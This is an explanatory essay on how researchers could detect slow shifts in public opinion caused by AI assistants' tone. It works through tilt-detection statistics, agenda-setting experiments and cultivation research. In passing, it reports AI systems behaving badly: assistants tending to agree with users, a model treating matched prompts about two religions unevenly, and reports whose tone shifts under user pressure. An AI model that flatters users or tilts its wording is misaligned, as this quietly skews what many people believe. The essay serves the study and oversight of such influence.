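# Detecting slow shifts in public belief caused by the tone of AI assistants

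## What a diffuse belief shift is and why one transcript cannot show it

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to look things up, draft text and think through decisions, and some of their questions bear on public issues such as taxes, vaccines, immigration and war. A diffuse belief shift is a change in public opinion that an assistant causes through a large number of conversations, each of which moves its user so little that neither the user nor an outside reader would notice. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 200 ended up on the other side of some issue because of the way an assistant habitually words its answers. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be six million people, and it could happen without a false statement or an open attempt to persuade in any of their transcripts.

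A diffuse belief shift caused by an assistant's tone is hard to measure because the assistant writes a new answer for each user, in private, and its maker keeps replacing the model. A newspaper, by contrast, prints the same article for every reader, and a researcher can retrieve it from an archive years later.

### How many people assistants reach

The figure of 1.2 billion is OpenAI's weekly audience, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That count is monthly, as SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) specified in August, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Adding the two wouldn't make sense either, since many people presumably use both.

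Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 24% used them every day. About six in seven chatbot users, or 42% of all adults, used them to search for information, and 13% of all adults got news from them. More adults, 60%, read the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Another 10% were not sure whether they had ever read one, which shows that people cannot always report their own exposure, meaning how much of an assistant's output on a subject they see.

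Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% of respondents worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. How people use chatbots for news matters at least as much as how many do. Of those users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. All of these requests require the assistant to characterise something, so its choice of words could influence what users believe.

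The news figures probably understate the relevant exposure, because someone who asks whether rent control works, or how a ballot measure would affect schools, may not think of that as getting news. In the week of the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. Measuring the share of all conversations that touch on politics requires usage logs.

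### Tone, tilt and belief shift

Tone is the manner of an answer, as distinct from the facts it contains. It covers word choice, emphasis, hedging, warmth and readiness to agree. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a sentence reporting that a speech was well received and that it contained controversial claims. With the same facts, the speech sounds dubious if the controversy is in the main clause and successful if the warm reception is there instead.

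An AI's tone can also change in practice while its factual conclusions stay the same. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) showed this with 480 AI-written reports on statistical results. The study varied the instruction that came with the data and used a second model to judge whether each report's conclusion had changed or only its tone. When the data came from an adequately sized study that had found no effect, an instruction to search hard for anything positive altered the tone in 90% of reports and the factual conclusion in none. Only 30 reports tested this combination, and the pressure came openly from the user, so the result has no direct bearing on politics. But a fact-checker could pass every one of those reports and miss the change in tone.

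A tilt is a consistent lean in an assistant's answers, measured over many answers. The term describes the assistant and implies nothing about intent or about users. Phan and colleagues looked for tilts by sending models matched requests about opposing subjects. In one pair, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and gave a ten-point list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered criticism of particular laws and movements, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. A reader who saw only the answer about Islam would find it cautious and reasonable. The caution looks selective only when compared with the answer about Christianity, and even then one pair could be an accident, so Phan and colleagues averaged over many pairs. They describe the resulting pattern as "only detectable in aggregate".

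A belief shift is a change in what people think that would not have happened without the assistant. Identifying one requires comparing what people think with what they would have thought without the assistant, which nobody can observe. A belief shift differs from a change in salience, which is how important people think an issue is, whichever side they take.

A belief shift, as defined here, is not necessarily harmful. Assistants can correct errors, sometimes with unusual success. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 US adults in all, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their belief fell, and it fell about as much when the researchers announced the AI's aim in advance, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the replies. Only instructing the AI to persuade without facts or arguments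 weakened the effect substantially. This is some evidence that a pleasant manner is not what changes people's minds, at least within one sitting and for this kind of belief. It doesn't show what months of slightly slanted wording would do.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to judge "good" influence by a standard that does not depend on which side gains. The standard comes from deliberative polls, in which organisers gather a random sample of citizens, provide balanced briefings and experts, and survey them before and after discussion. In an experiment with 4,088 Americans, conversations with six AI models moved opinion on 65 proposals in broadly the same directions as earlier deliberative polls had. This is somewhat reassuring, but *DeliberationBench* notes that quite different processes could produce the same movement, and someone still has to decide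 what counts as neutral or legitimate.

### Three questions that need separate evidence

It is easy to confuse three separate questions: whether the assistant's answers changed, whether people's beliefs changed, and whether the change in the answers caused the change in beliefs.

A new model might describe nuclear power more warmly than the old one did, but users might skim past the adjectives and keep their opinions. Public support might rise because electricity bills rose, without any influence from an assistant. Or the model's answers and public opinion might both become more favorable in the same year because the model learned from recent articles that people also read. In that last case, an analyst would find a change in tone, a change in opinion and a strong correlation between them, even though the assistant had not caused the change in opinion.

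Users can also influence the answers they get. Assistants tend to agree with the people they talk to, so a user who has already come to support nuclear power will ask about it more favorably and get a more favorable reply. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) describe how this complicates even a randomized experiment. They imagine researchers randomly assigning people to a rude chatbot. A therapist calms it down within a few turns, while an internet troll trades insults with it. Their conversations differ for reasons that may also shape their politics. The experiment therefore measures the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot, but it can't measure the effect of a rude conversation without further assumptions.

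A single transcript cannot show a diffuse belief shift. It doesn't include the thousands of other answers that would reveal a tilt in the assistant's tone, and it usually doesn't record what the user believed before and after. It also cannot show what the same user would have come to think without the assistant.

### A two-point tilt, worked through

The question about answers is the easiest of the three, but even there a small tilt is hard to detect. An example would be an assistant that describes some policy favourably in 52% of its answers when an even-handed one would do so in 50%.

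If a tilted assistant answers favourably 52% of the time and an untilted one 50%, a single favourable answer is 0.52 / 0.50 = 1.04 times as probable from the tilted assistant. This likelihood ratio should move a reader who began at even odds from 50% to 51% confidence that the assistant is tilted. An unfavourable answer has a ratio of 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 and moves the same reader down to 49%. Because a tilted assistant gives nearly as many unfavourable answers as favourable ones, the evidence almost cancels out. On average, it takes roughly 3,700 answers from a tilted assistant to bring the odds of a tilt to 20 to 1.

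A conventional test needs somewhat more. Two choices fix its size. The 5% significance level means that an assistant with no tilt will set off a false alarm in one test out of twenty. The 80% power means that a tilt of the stated size will set off the alarm in four tests out of five. In units of sampling error these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8, and 2.8 squared is 7.84. The number of answers is then

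n = 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900,

where p is the benchmark share of favourable answers (0.5) and d is the tilt (0.02). With 4,900 answers the sampling error is 0.5 / √4,900, or about 0.7 percentage points. The alarm goes off when the favourable share rises above 51.4% or drops below 48.6%, and an assistant whose true share is 52% will usually land beyond the upper line.

Because d enters as a square, halving the tilt quadruples the work:

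| Answers scored | Sampling error (percentage points) | Smallest tilt the test would usually find (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 4,900 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 19,600 | 0.36 | 1 |

These are best-case numbers, and they treat the 50% benchmark as known. A test that compares an old version of an assistant with a new one has sampling error in both sets of answers, so it needs about 9,800 answers from each version. If the scorer mislabels one in ten answers in either direction, a true tilt of 2 points is measured as 1.6, and the number of answers needed rises from 4,900 to about 7,700. The formula also assumes that answers are independent draws. Sending one question 4,900 times measures the tilt on that question precisely but reveals very little about other questions.

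Still, an outsider with ordinary access can collect a few thousand answers at little cost. The test detects a tilt in the assistant's answers. It uses no data about people, so the result is compatible with a large belief shift, a tiny one or none. Detecting a change in beliefs requires a separate sample of people, which for small changes usually has to be much larger than the sample of answers.

### Measuring people instead of answers

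Surveys use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and about two-thirds of them fall within 25 points of the average, the SD is about 25, and a shift of 0.02 SD is half a point. Costello and colleagues cite effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD from earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs and call these effects unusually large. Those experiments used open argument aimed at one belief, so the effect of tone alone is presumably far smaller.

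To separate the assistant's effect from everything else going on, a study needs a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the exposure. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, a randomly chosen quarter of participants chatted about travel instead of policy. After the policy conversations, opinions had spread further apart by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. This before-and-after change was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not. Without the travel group, the change could have been read as evidence that AI conversations polarise people.

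Outside an experiment, a fair comparison group is hard to find because people choose whether to use assistants. In the Reuters Institute data, 19% of people with an extreme interest in news used chatbots for it, against 7% of those with little interest. Use was also higher on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) than in the population as a whole. A simple comparison of users with non-users would reflect these differences, and a researcher could easily mistake them for effects of the assistant.

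Every study also has a smallest detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study of its size would usually find. The right-hand column of the table lists it for tests of answers, but surveys and experiments on people have one too. Costello and colleagues calculated that 350 people in their standard dialogue and 150 in each altered version would give 80% power to detect a halving of the effect. If an alteration had reduced the effect by only a tenth, they would probably have missed it. "No effect found" therefore always means no effect above a certain size, and in studies of slow opinion shifts that size is often the most important number.

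The comparison is further complicated by spillover, which is influence that reaches people in the comparison group through those who were exposed. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, traces the idea to the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, whose work in the 1950s found that media influence is mostly indirect, passing through people who follow the news and discuss it with those around them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a network in which 60% of users communicate through an AI with a consistent lean. The average opinion of the whole network moved in the AI's direction, and it moved further when people were less stubborn. The simulation is only as realistic as its assumptions about people, but spillover of this kind can make a comparison understate the effect. If users move by two points and then persuade their non-using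 friends to move by one, comparing the two groups shows an effect of one point, even though everyone has moved by at least that much.

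## How agenda-setting research measures which issues people think matter

Agenda-setting researchers study whether media attention to an issue changes its salience, or how important the public thinks it is. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) recounts how the idea grew out of work by American researchers in the 1940s, who expected to find propaganda changing minds but found that voters were hard to persuade. In the early 1960s, the political scientist Bernard Cohen argued that the press often fails to tell people what to think but succeeds in telling them what to think about.

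An assistant could have the same power without favoring either side. Someone who asks which issues matter in an election might get a list headed by immigration and crime, or one headed by health care and housing. Both lists could be accurate and politely worded. If hundreds of millions of people kept getting the first list, immigration might well become a bigger issue than it otherwise would.

### Comparing two rankings

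The basic method has three steps. Researchers first count how much coverage each issue received over some weeks. They then ask a sample of the public a version of a question that the polling firm Gallup has used for decades: "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" Finally, they rank the issues by coverage and by the number of people who named them, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

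| Issue | Rank in coverage | Rank among the public | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Immigration | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Health care | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Crime | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Climate | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Education | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Defence | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an issue's two ranks and n is the number of issues. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Here the squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/336, or 0.86.

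With seven issues, a rank correlation must reach 0.714 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for positive agreement. Interviewing 10,000 people instead of 100 makes the public's ranking more precise, but the study still has only seven data points. Most studies use about seven issues because people can't recall many more, so a single comparison of rankings can detect only a very strong relationship.

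Rankings also hide small changes. If the share of people naming crime rose from 10% to 11%, crime would probably keep its place. Tracking the shares is better, but it takes large surveys. With two surveys of 1,000 people each, a researcher could usually detect a rise from 10% only if it were at least about four percentage points. Detecting a one-point rise would take about 15,000 people in each survey.

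Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw carried out the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet chosen a candidate, and compared their concerns with the news coverage available to them. The correlation was 0.97 for prominent news items and 0.98 for minor ones. McCombs and Shaw argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a story and its position.

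Those correlations came from a handful of issues in one town, and later work found weaker ones. Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem pooled 90 studies in a 2007 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.53. Squaring that gives 0.28, so differences in coverage are typically associated with a little over a quarter of the variation in public concern. This association is substantial, but it doesn't measure how much coverage changes public concern.

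### Does coverage come first?

Editors choose stories they expect readers to care about, so public concern can drive coverage. Events can also drive both, as when rising prices lead reporters to write about inflation and the public to worry about it.

Time-lag designs address the first problem by measuring both agendas repeatedly. If coverage in March predicts concern in April better than concern in March predicts coverage in April, the coverage probably came first. Iyengar and colleagues judged that studies over time had done better than single snapshots, and cited work by Michael MacKuen showing that American concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation had closely followed changes in national coverage over two decades. But lags don't remove the problem of events. Newspapers report a factory closure the next morning, while its effects spread through a town over months, so coverage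 would precede concern even if it had no effect on concern.

To find out which way the causation ran, Iyengar and colleagues altered the news that people watched. In two experiments, in November 1980 and February 1981, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to converted offices at Yale on six consecutive days. They filled in questionnaires on the first and last days, and on the four days between they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from a television archive. They had also asked participants not to watch the national news at home, where they might have noticed the difference.

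In the first experiment, 13 people saw about 18 minutes of added stories on weaknesses in American defence, and 15 saw no defence stories. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before viewing and second afterwards, while its rank in the comparison group did not change. In the second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw defence stories. Extra coverage of inflation had no detectable effect, but participants had already rated it 18.5 out of 20, which left almost no room for a rise.

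An experiment with groups of 13 and 15 people can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, roughly fifty times the 0.02 SD shift used as an example earlier. The researchers also assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to each version, and people who watch together may influence one another, so the estimates were less precise than they would be with individual assignment. The experiments established that coverage can cause concern, but they are a poor guide to how much it usually causes. The final questionnaire also came only 24 hours after the last broadcast.

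Salience matters politically partly because of what Iyengar and colleagues call priming. When viewers judged the president's overall performance, they gave more weight to the problems the newscasts had emphasised. A president with a good record on defence and a bad one on the economy would therefore gain from a month of defence stories, even if nobody changed their mind about either record.

Santia, Pingree and colleagues (2022), in *Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience*, made the experiment more like ordinary reading by running an online news portal for 12 days. They randomly gave participants more or fewer real, current stories on three topics. They also changed how high stories on two other topics appeared in a sidebar of trending or recommended items. Both changes affected which issues participants thought important, regardless of party. Placing stories about anti-Black racism higher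 in the sidebar also raised the perceived importance of immigration, especially among Republicans. A study that tracked only the emphasised topic would have missed this spillover, which could also occur when an assistant often brings up one subject.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe the extension of agenda-setting theory from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, meaning the aspects of an issue that coverage emphasises. This brings the theory closer to tone. For example, one answer about nuclear power may be mostly about construction costs, and another of the same length mostly about emissions. Counting how often an assistant mentions nuclear power would show no difference between them.

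### An experiment on the whole country

When real outlets publish an article, its effects can spread to almost any comparison group in the same country and bias the comparison. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) avoided this by treating the whole United States as one subject and comparing one week with another.

The researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, 33 of which took part in the final experiments. Each experiment began with one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets volunteered for it, agreed on a narrower subject and wrote their articles in advance, avoiding breaking news. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major events in that area, and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. During the other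 week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.

The coin flip rules out reverse causation, because public interest has no influence on which week gets the articles. It also keeps surprise events from biasing the comparison, because they are as likely to fall in one week as in the other. Spillover between people isn't a problem either, since any conversation the articles start, anywhere in the country, counts as part of the effect. The drawback is a small sample. King and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that an experiment that may reach millions of people counts as a single observation.

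The researchers ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in publication weeks and 7.72 in comparison weeks. These roughly three extra articles, mostly from small outlets, led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts in the policy area over the following six days. The study's headline increase of 62.7% compares those extra posts with the volume of one average day. Compared with the volume of the whole period, the increase was 10.4%. Discussion rose most on the first day, by 19.4%, and had returned to normal by about the sixth. More people were posting, so a few people posting more often can't explain the result. The increase was about the same among Democrats and Republicans, among men and women, and in every region.

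King and colleagues also found that the balance of opinion in the posts moved by about 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles had taken. The articles prompted posts from both opponents and supporters, but more from supporters. This result is much less secure than the increase in volume, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers tested five or six days together. It also does not show that anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed with the articles may have become more willing to post.

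The experiment shows that researchers can detect an aggregate effect without tracking individuals, though they needed control over timing and a public record of what people were talking about. The estimate was imprecise. Because each observation took so many resources, the team kept adding experiments until the result passed the 5% significance threshold and then stopped. A rough margin of error therefore runs from about zero to about twice the estimate, although values near the estimate are the most likely. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many experiments, or 140, and running them at the same pace would take six years.

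Alternating "on" and "off" weeks works for news articles because their effect fades within days. If months of slightly slanted wording from an assistant changed opinion slowly and the change persisted, the effect of each "on" week would carry over into the next "off" week, and the comparison would understate the total effect. The design therefore suits short bursts of attention better than the slow accumulation studied in cultivation research.

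### What assistants put on the agenda

Researchers have begun to apply the method's first step, counting attention, to assistants. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers before the European Parliament and US presidential elections of 2024. Their queries named no party or candidate. In the US part, ChatGPT and Copilot rarely mentioned parties or politicians. They always answered, though, when asked which issues the user should care about most, so an assistant can evidently set an agenda without taking sides.

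The search engines' results were less balanced than the chatbots' answers. Of the issues that Google's results mentioned before the US election, 83% mattered more to Republican voters, and the figure was still 62% after Damião and colleagues excluded the economy. The chatbots' European answers did over-represent far-right and Green parties and politicians. Only 77 of the chatbot answers concerned the US. By the formula in the previous section, a sample of that size would usually reveal a tilt of about 16 percentage points but miss anything much smaller.

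Whether an agenda counts as skewed depends on the standard it is compared with. Damião and colleagues compared the attention that parties and issues received with past election results, polls and news coverage, because each gives a different answer. Stefan Geiß (2026) compared AI chatbots, search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. For ordinary queries, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news. However, they gave roughly equal attention to all the major parties, while the news concentrated on the large ones. The chatbots therefore favoured smaller parties relative to news coverage, but if the standard is equal treatment, the news favoured large ones.

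When the query included personal information such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots tailored the Norwegian answers to it, emphasising a different set of issues and parties. Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact on the campaign, because few voters used them and most of those who did asked conventional questions. Geiß inferred this from how people used chatbots and what such queries return, rather than from measuring whether users' priorities changed. The conclusion would weaken as more people adopt assistants and tell them more about themselves.

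*Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) reports a seven-day Dutch survey of 352 people in October 2021. Of these, 112 got their news mainly through the voice assistant Google Assistant, 126 through Facebook and 114 through the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Every day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers checked whether each person's issues appeared in that day's top five for the whole sample and for users of the same channel.

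The researchers had expected the assistant's users to agree with one another more than Facebook users did but less than the website's readers did. Instead, Facebook users and website readers agreed to a similar degree, and the assistant's users tended to agree less than either group. This held even when the researchers compared the assistant's users only with one another. That is a reason to doubt that the assistant was giving all its users one distinctive agenda, which would have made them more alike.

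The evidence that the assistant caused the disagreement is weak. Participants had chosen their own channels, and the study's controls for age, education and political interest probably didn't capture every difference between the groups. Some of the assistant's users may have got news elsewhere too. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* doesn't record what the assistant told each person, so it can't match the agenda someone heard with the agenda they reported. In 2021, Google Assistant mostly passed on items from news outlets, whereas today's chatbots write their own answers.

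### When there is no shared agenda

The original method assumes that a community's media have one agenda and that most people meet it in roughly the same form. That assumption was roughly right for Chapel Hill in 1968, but it fails when an assistant's emphasis depends on the question and on what the user has said about themselves, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average.

Suppose 90% of election queries are conventional, and 20% of the answers to them mention immigration. Another 5% come from users who mention that they are conservative, and 50% of the answers they get mention immigration. The last 5% come from users who mention that they are progressive, and 10% of the answers they get mention it. The overall average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 10, or 21%. An analyst who looked only at the average would see almost nothing unusual, although immigration came up five times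 as often for conservative users as for progressive ones.

Personalisation also makes reverse causation harder to rule out, because people who already worry about immigration will ask an assistant about it and so read more about it. The informative exposure is to issues the assistant raises on its own, in answers to open questions or in suggestions at the end of a response.

To replace the single agenda, researchers can score answers separately for each kind of query and weight them by how often people ask it, which requires usage logs or donated chat histories. They can pair each person's exposure with that person's list of important problems, and repeat both measurements over time. They can also treat agreement between people as an outcome, as the Dutch study did, because an assistant might make people's rankings of issues less alike without changing the national ranking. To establish cause,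 they can randomly vary how often an assistant brings up a topic for different users, much as Santia and colleagues varied the stories in their portal. Such an experiment again requires large samples of people and again faces spillover between users.

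## How cultivation research measures the slow effect of heavy exposure

Cultivation research studies whether people who spend years with a medium gradually come to see the world as the medium presents it. The communication scholar George Gerbner began the work in 1967–68 with a study of television violence for a US national commission. Television's influence was hard to measure, as an AI assistant's is, partly because nearly everyone used it and no single programme had to change anyone's mind. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, cultivation researchers ask whether television as a whole promotes stability or generational shifts, rather than immediate change in individuals.

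### From the screen to the survey

*Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes a two-step method. The first step is to count what television shows. Each year, usually in the autumn, the researchers recorded one week of the US networks' evening and weekend-morning drama. After about four weeks of training, 12 to 16 coders worked in pairs, and two pairs coded each programme independently. They noted who committed violence, who suffered it and what kind of person each main character was. The researchers wanted the pattern that a regular viewer would see across many programmes, so individual plots mattered little.

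The second step is a survey. In evening drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed or suffered violence, while official figures showed 0.32 violent crimes per 100 Americans. The researchers therefore asked people whether their chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten, which they called the "television answer", or one in 100. The crime figure covers a whole year, so even one in 100 a week is much too high, but the method still works as long as television's influence would make heavy viewers choose the television answer more often.

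The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. Gerbner and colleagues calculated it for attitudes to women, using four questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The questions included whether a woman should work if her husband could support her and whether the respondent would vote for a qualified woman for president. On television, only 19.4% of married female characters had jobs, so the researchers treated the more sexist responses as the television answer. Of the light viewers, who watched an hour or less a day, 35% gave that answer, compared with 40% of medium viewers and 45% of heavy viewers. The differential was therefore +10 percentage points.

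The surveys had roughly 980 light viewers and 1,110 heavy ones. If these were simple random samples, the differential would have a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, and the study would usually detect only differentials of about six points or more. Detecting a two-point differential would take more than 9,000 people in each group.

A differential can also be small because nearly all light viewers already hold the belief. In a 1979 survey, 94% of light viewers and 98% of heavy viewers agreed that crime was rising, so the differential was four points and couldn't have exceeded six.

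The size of the cultivation differential depends partly on where researchers draw the line between light and heavy viewing. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, found no common practice. One study counted three hours a day as heavy viewing, while another required more than four. If each extra hour had the same effect, the second study would report a larger differential because its two groups were further apart. Potter also noted that exposure figures always came from viewers' own reports, which contain errors.

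### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Correlations avoid the problem of cut-offs because they use the whole range of viewing. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09 between viewing and the beliefs that television would be expected to encourage. In 2021, they and Erik Hermann conducted a much larger meta-analysis of 406 independent samples and found an average of 0.107, which had stayed stable over the decades. For social media, the same three researchers found an average of 0.123 across 66 samples in *Cultivation and social media* (2023). Morgan was one of Gerbner's co-authors in 1980, so these appraisals come partly from within the programme.

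A correlation of 0.1 means that people whose viewing is one standard deviation (SD) above average score, on average, 0.1 SD above the mean on the belief. On a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 25, that is 2.5 points. Viewing accounts for only 1% of the variation in the belief, because 0.1 squared is 0.01. If researchers split people into two equal groups by viewing, about 53% of the heavier viewers would be above the median on the belief, compared with 47% of the lighter viewers. This relationship is too weak to predict what a particular viewer thinks. But if the whole correlation were causal, a one-SD increase in everyone's viewing would move the average belief by 0.1 SD, five times the 0.02 SD in the earlier example.

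Detecting a correlation of size r takes about 7.84/r² people, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. That is about 784 people for a correlation of 0.1, the size of an ordinary opinion poll, and about 19,600 for a correlation of 0.02.

A correlation of 0.1 is much harder to explain than to detect, because other traits can easily produce one. Gerbner and colleagues combined three survey questions about whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful into a "Mean World Index". The index had a correlation of 0.12 with television viewing and −0.28 with education, so more educated people tended to be less mistrustful. If education also had a correlation of −0.3 with viewing, it would produce a correlation of −0.3 × −0.28, or about 0.08, between viewing and mistrust even if television had no effect. Adjusting for education removes that part. In Gerbner's data, a small correlation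 remained after adjustment for all the measured traits together, but unmeasured traits could still have contributed to it.

### The critics

In 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald tested this kind of explanation in Toronto. They also found that heavy viewers were more afraid of crime. But once they accounted for the amount of crime in each person's neighbourhood, viewing no longer predicted fear. People in dangerous areas have good reason to be afraid, and they may also stay home more and watch more television.

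Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch then reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. The team had mostly adjusted for one trait at a time. When Hughes and Hirsch adjusted for several at once, the relationships shrank or disappeared. Hirsch also separated people who watched no television from light viewers, and found that non-viewers were often more fearful and alienated than light viewers. If exposure steadily increased fear, non-viewers should have been the least fearful.

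Gerbner and colleagues accepted that the overall link between television viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when several variables were controlled for at once. They replied that an average effect of zero can hide real effects in particular groups, and proposed two processes that would produce this pattern.

In cultivation research, mainstreaming means that heavy viewing draws people with different starting points towards the same outlook, so some groups' scores rise and others' fall. Heavy viewing was associated with more mistrust among white respondents but less among non-white respondents, who were more mistrustful to begin with. On a question about the chance of violence, 84% of people with low incomes gave the television answer, meaning the one closer to how television portrays the world, whether they watched a little or a lot. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers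 gave that answer, but the share among heavy viewers was close to the low-income level.

The other process is resonance, in which television has more effect on people whose circumstances resemble what it shows. Gerbner and colleagues pointed out that in Toronto the link between viewing and fear had held among residents of high-crime areas. They also asked Americans whether elderly people were the most likely victims of violent crime, which they were not. The cultivation differential was −3 points among people under 30, +4 in the middle age group and +13 among those over 55.

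Opposite effects can cancel out, as the earlier example of personalised election answers showed, so the critics' near-zero averages don't rule out an influence. But mainstreaming and resonance together can explain almost any result. If a fearful group shows no link with viewing, researchers can say it was already in the mainstream, and if it shows a strong link, they can say television resonated with its experience. Gerbner and colleagues used both explanations for low-income respondents. The group as a whole showed no link between viewing and answers to the question about the chance of violence, which the researchers attributed to mainstreaming. Yet among low-income city residents, viewing had a correlation of 0.26 with an index that included the same question, which the researchers attributed to resonance. That correlation fell to 0.13 after adjustment for other traits.

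Looking for effects in subgroups after an overall effect has disappeared also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who tests 12 independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 46% chance of finding at least one significant result even if no effect exists. The 84% figure may simply be close to a ceiling, an explanation that Gerbner and colleagues mentioned but did not prefer. Mainstreaming would be much more convincing if researchers named the groups in advance, predicted which way each would move, and followed the same people over time.

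Gerbner and colleagues had some longitudinal evidence from 349 New Jersey schoolchildren. Heavier television viewing in one year predicted more fear and mistrust the next, after adjustment for earlier attitudes, IQ and family background. Earlier fear also predicted later viewing, so influence may have run in both directions. Among boys, heavy viewing was associated with rising fear in those who started with little and falling fear in those who started with a lot. This pattern is consistent with mainstreaming, but it comes from only about 70 boys.

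Later work answered part of Doob and Macdonald's objection. *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime* (Romer, Jamieson and Aday, 2003) used national surveys and a survey of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents, and found that people who watched local television news were more afraid of crime regardless of local crime rates. This finding covers local news rather than television as a whole, and people still chose whether to watch it.

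Experiments give better evidence of cause. Abdallah and Jöckel (2022), in *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews*, cite one in which people watched a reality show with or without a rags-to-riches competition. The results supported a causal effect on belief in economic mobility. Abdallah and Jöckel also distinguish "first-order" effects, on estimates such as how common violent crime is, from "second-order" effects, on attitudes and values. Experiments suggest that people make these estimates when asked, using whatever examples come to mind, but form attitudes while watching. Tone seems more likely to shape attitudes during exposure, so a survey that asked only for factual estimates could miss its influence.

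The evidence makes a small causal effect of television on some beliefs plausible, but it does not show that the effect equals the pooled correlation of about 0.1. That correlation could overstate the effect because of unmeasured traits, or understate it because of errors in reported viewing or because nearly everyone watches television.

### When almost everyone is exposed

Comparing heavy and light viewers measures the effect of the extra viewing. The total effect of television is the difference between what people think now and what they would think if television did not exist. Gerbner and colleagues recognised that when nearly everyone watches, researchers cannot find an unexposed control group that is otherwise like the viewers.

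This is the saturation problem, and the invented figures below show how badly it can mislead. Light viewers make up a quarter of the population, medium viewers half, and heavy viewers a quarter. The three viewer columns show how many percentage points television has added to the share of each group that holds a given belief.

| How the effect builds up | Light | Medium | Heavy | Cultivation differential | Average effect on the population |
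|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly with each hour | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Mostly in the first hour | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Equally for everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The difference between heavy and light viewers is largest where television's total effect is smallest. If television has shifted everyone's beliefs by ten points, heavy and light viewers give the same answers, and a survey comparing them finds no effect. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the same point about smoking in 1985. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he argued, studies comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

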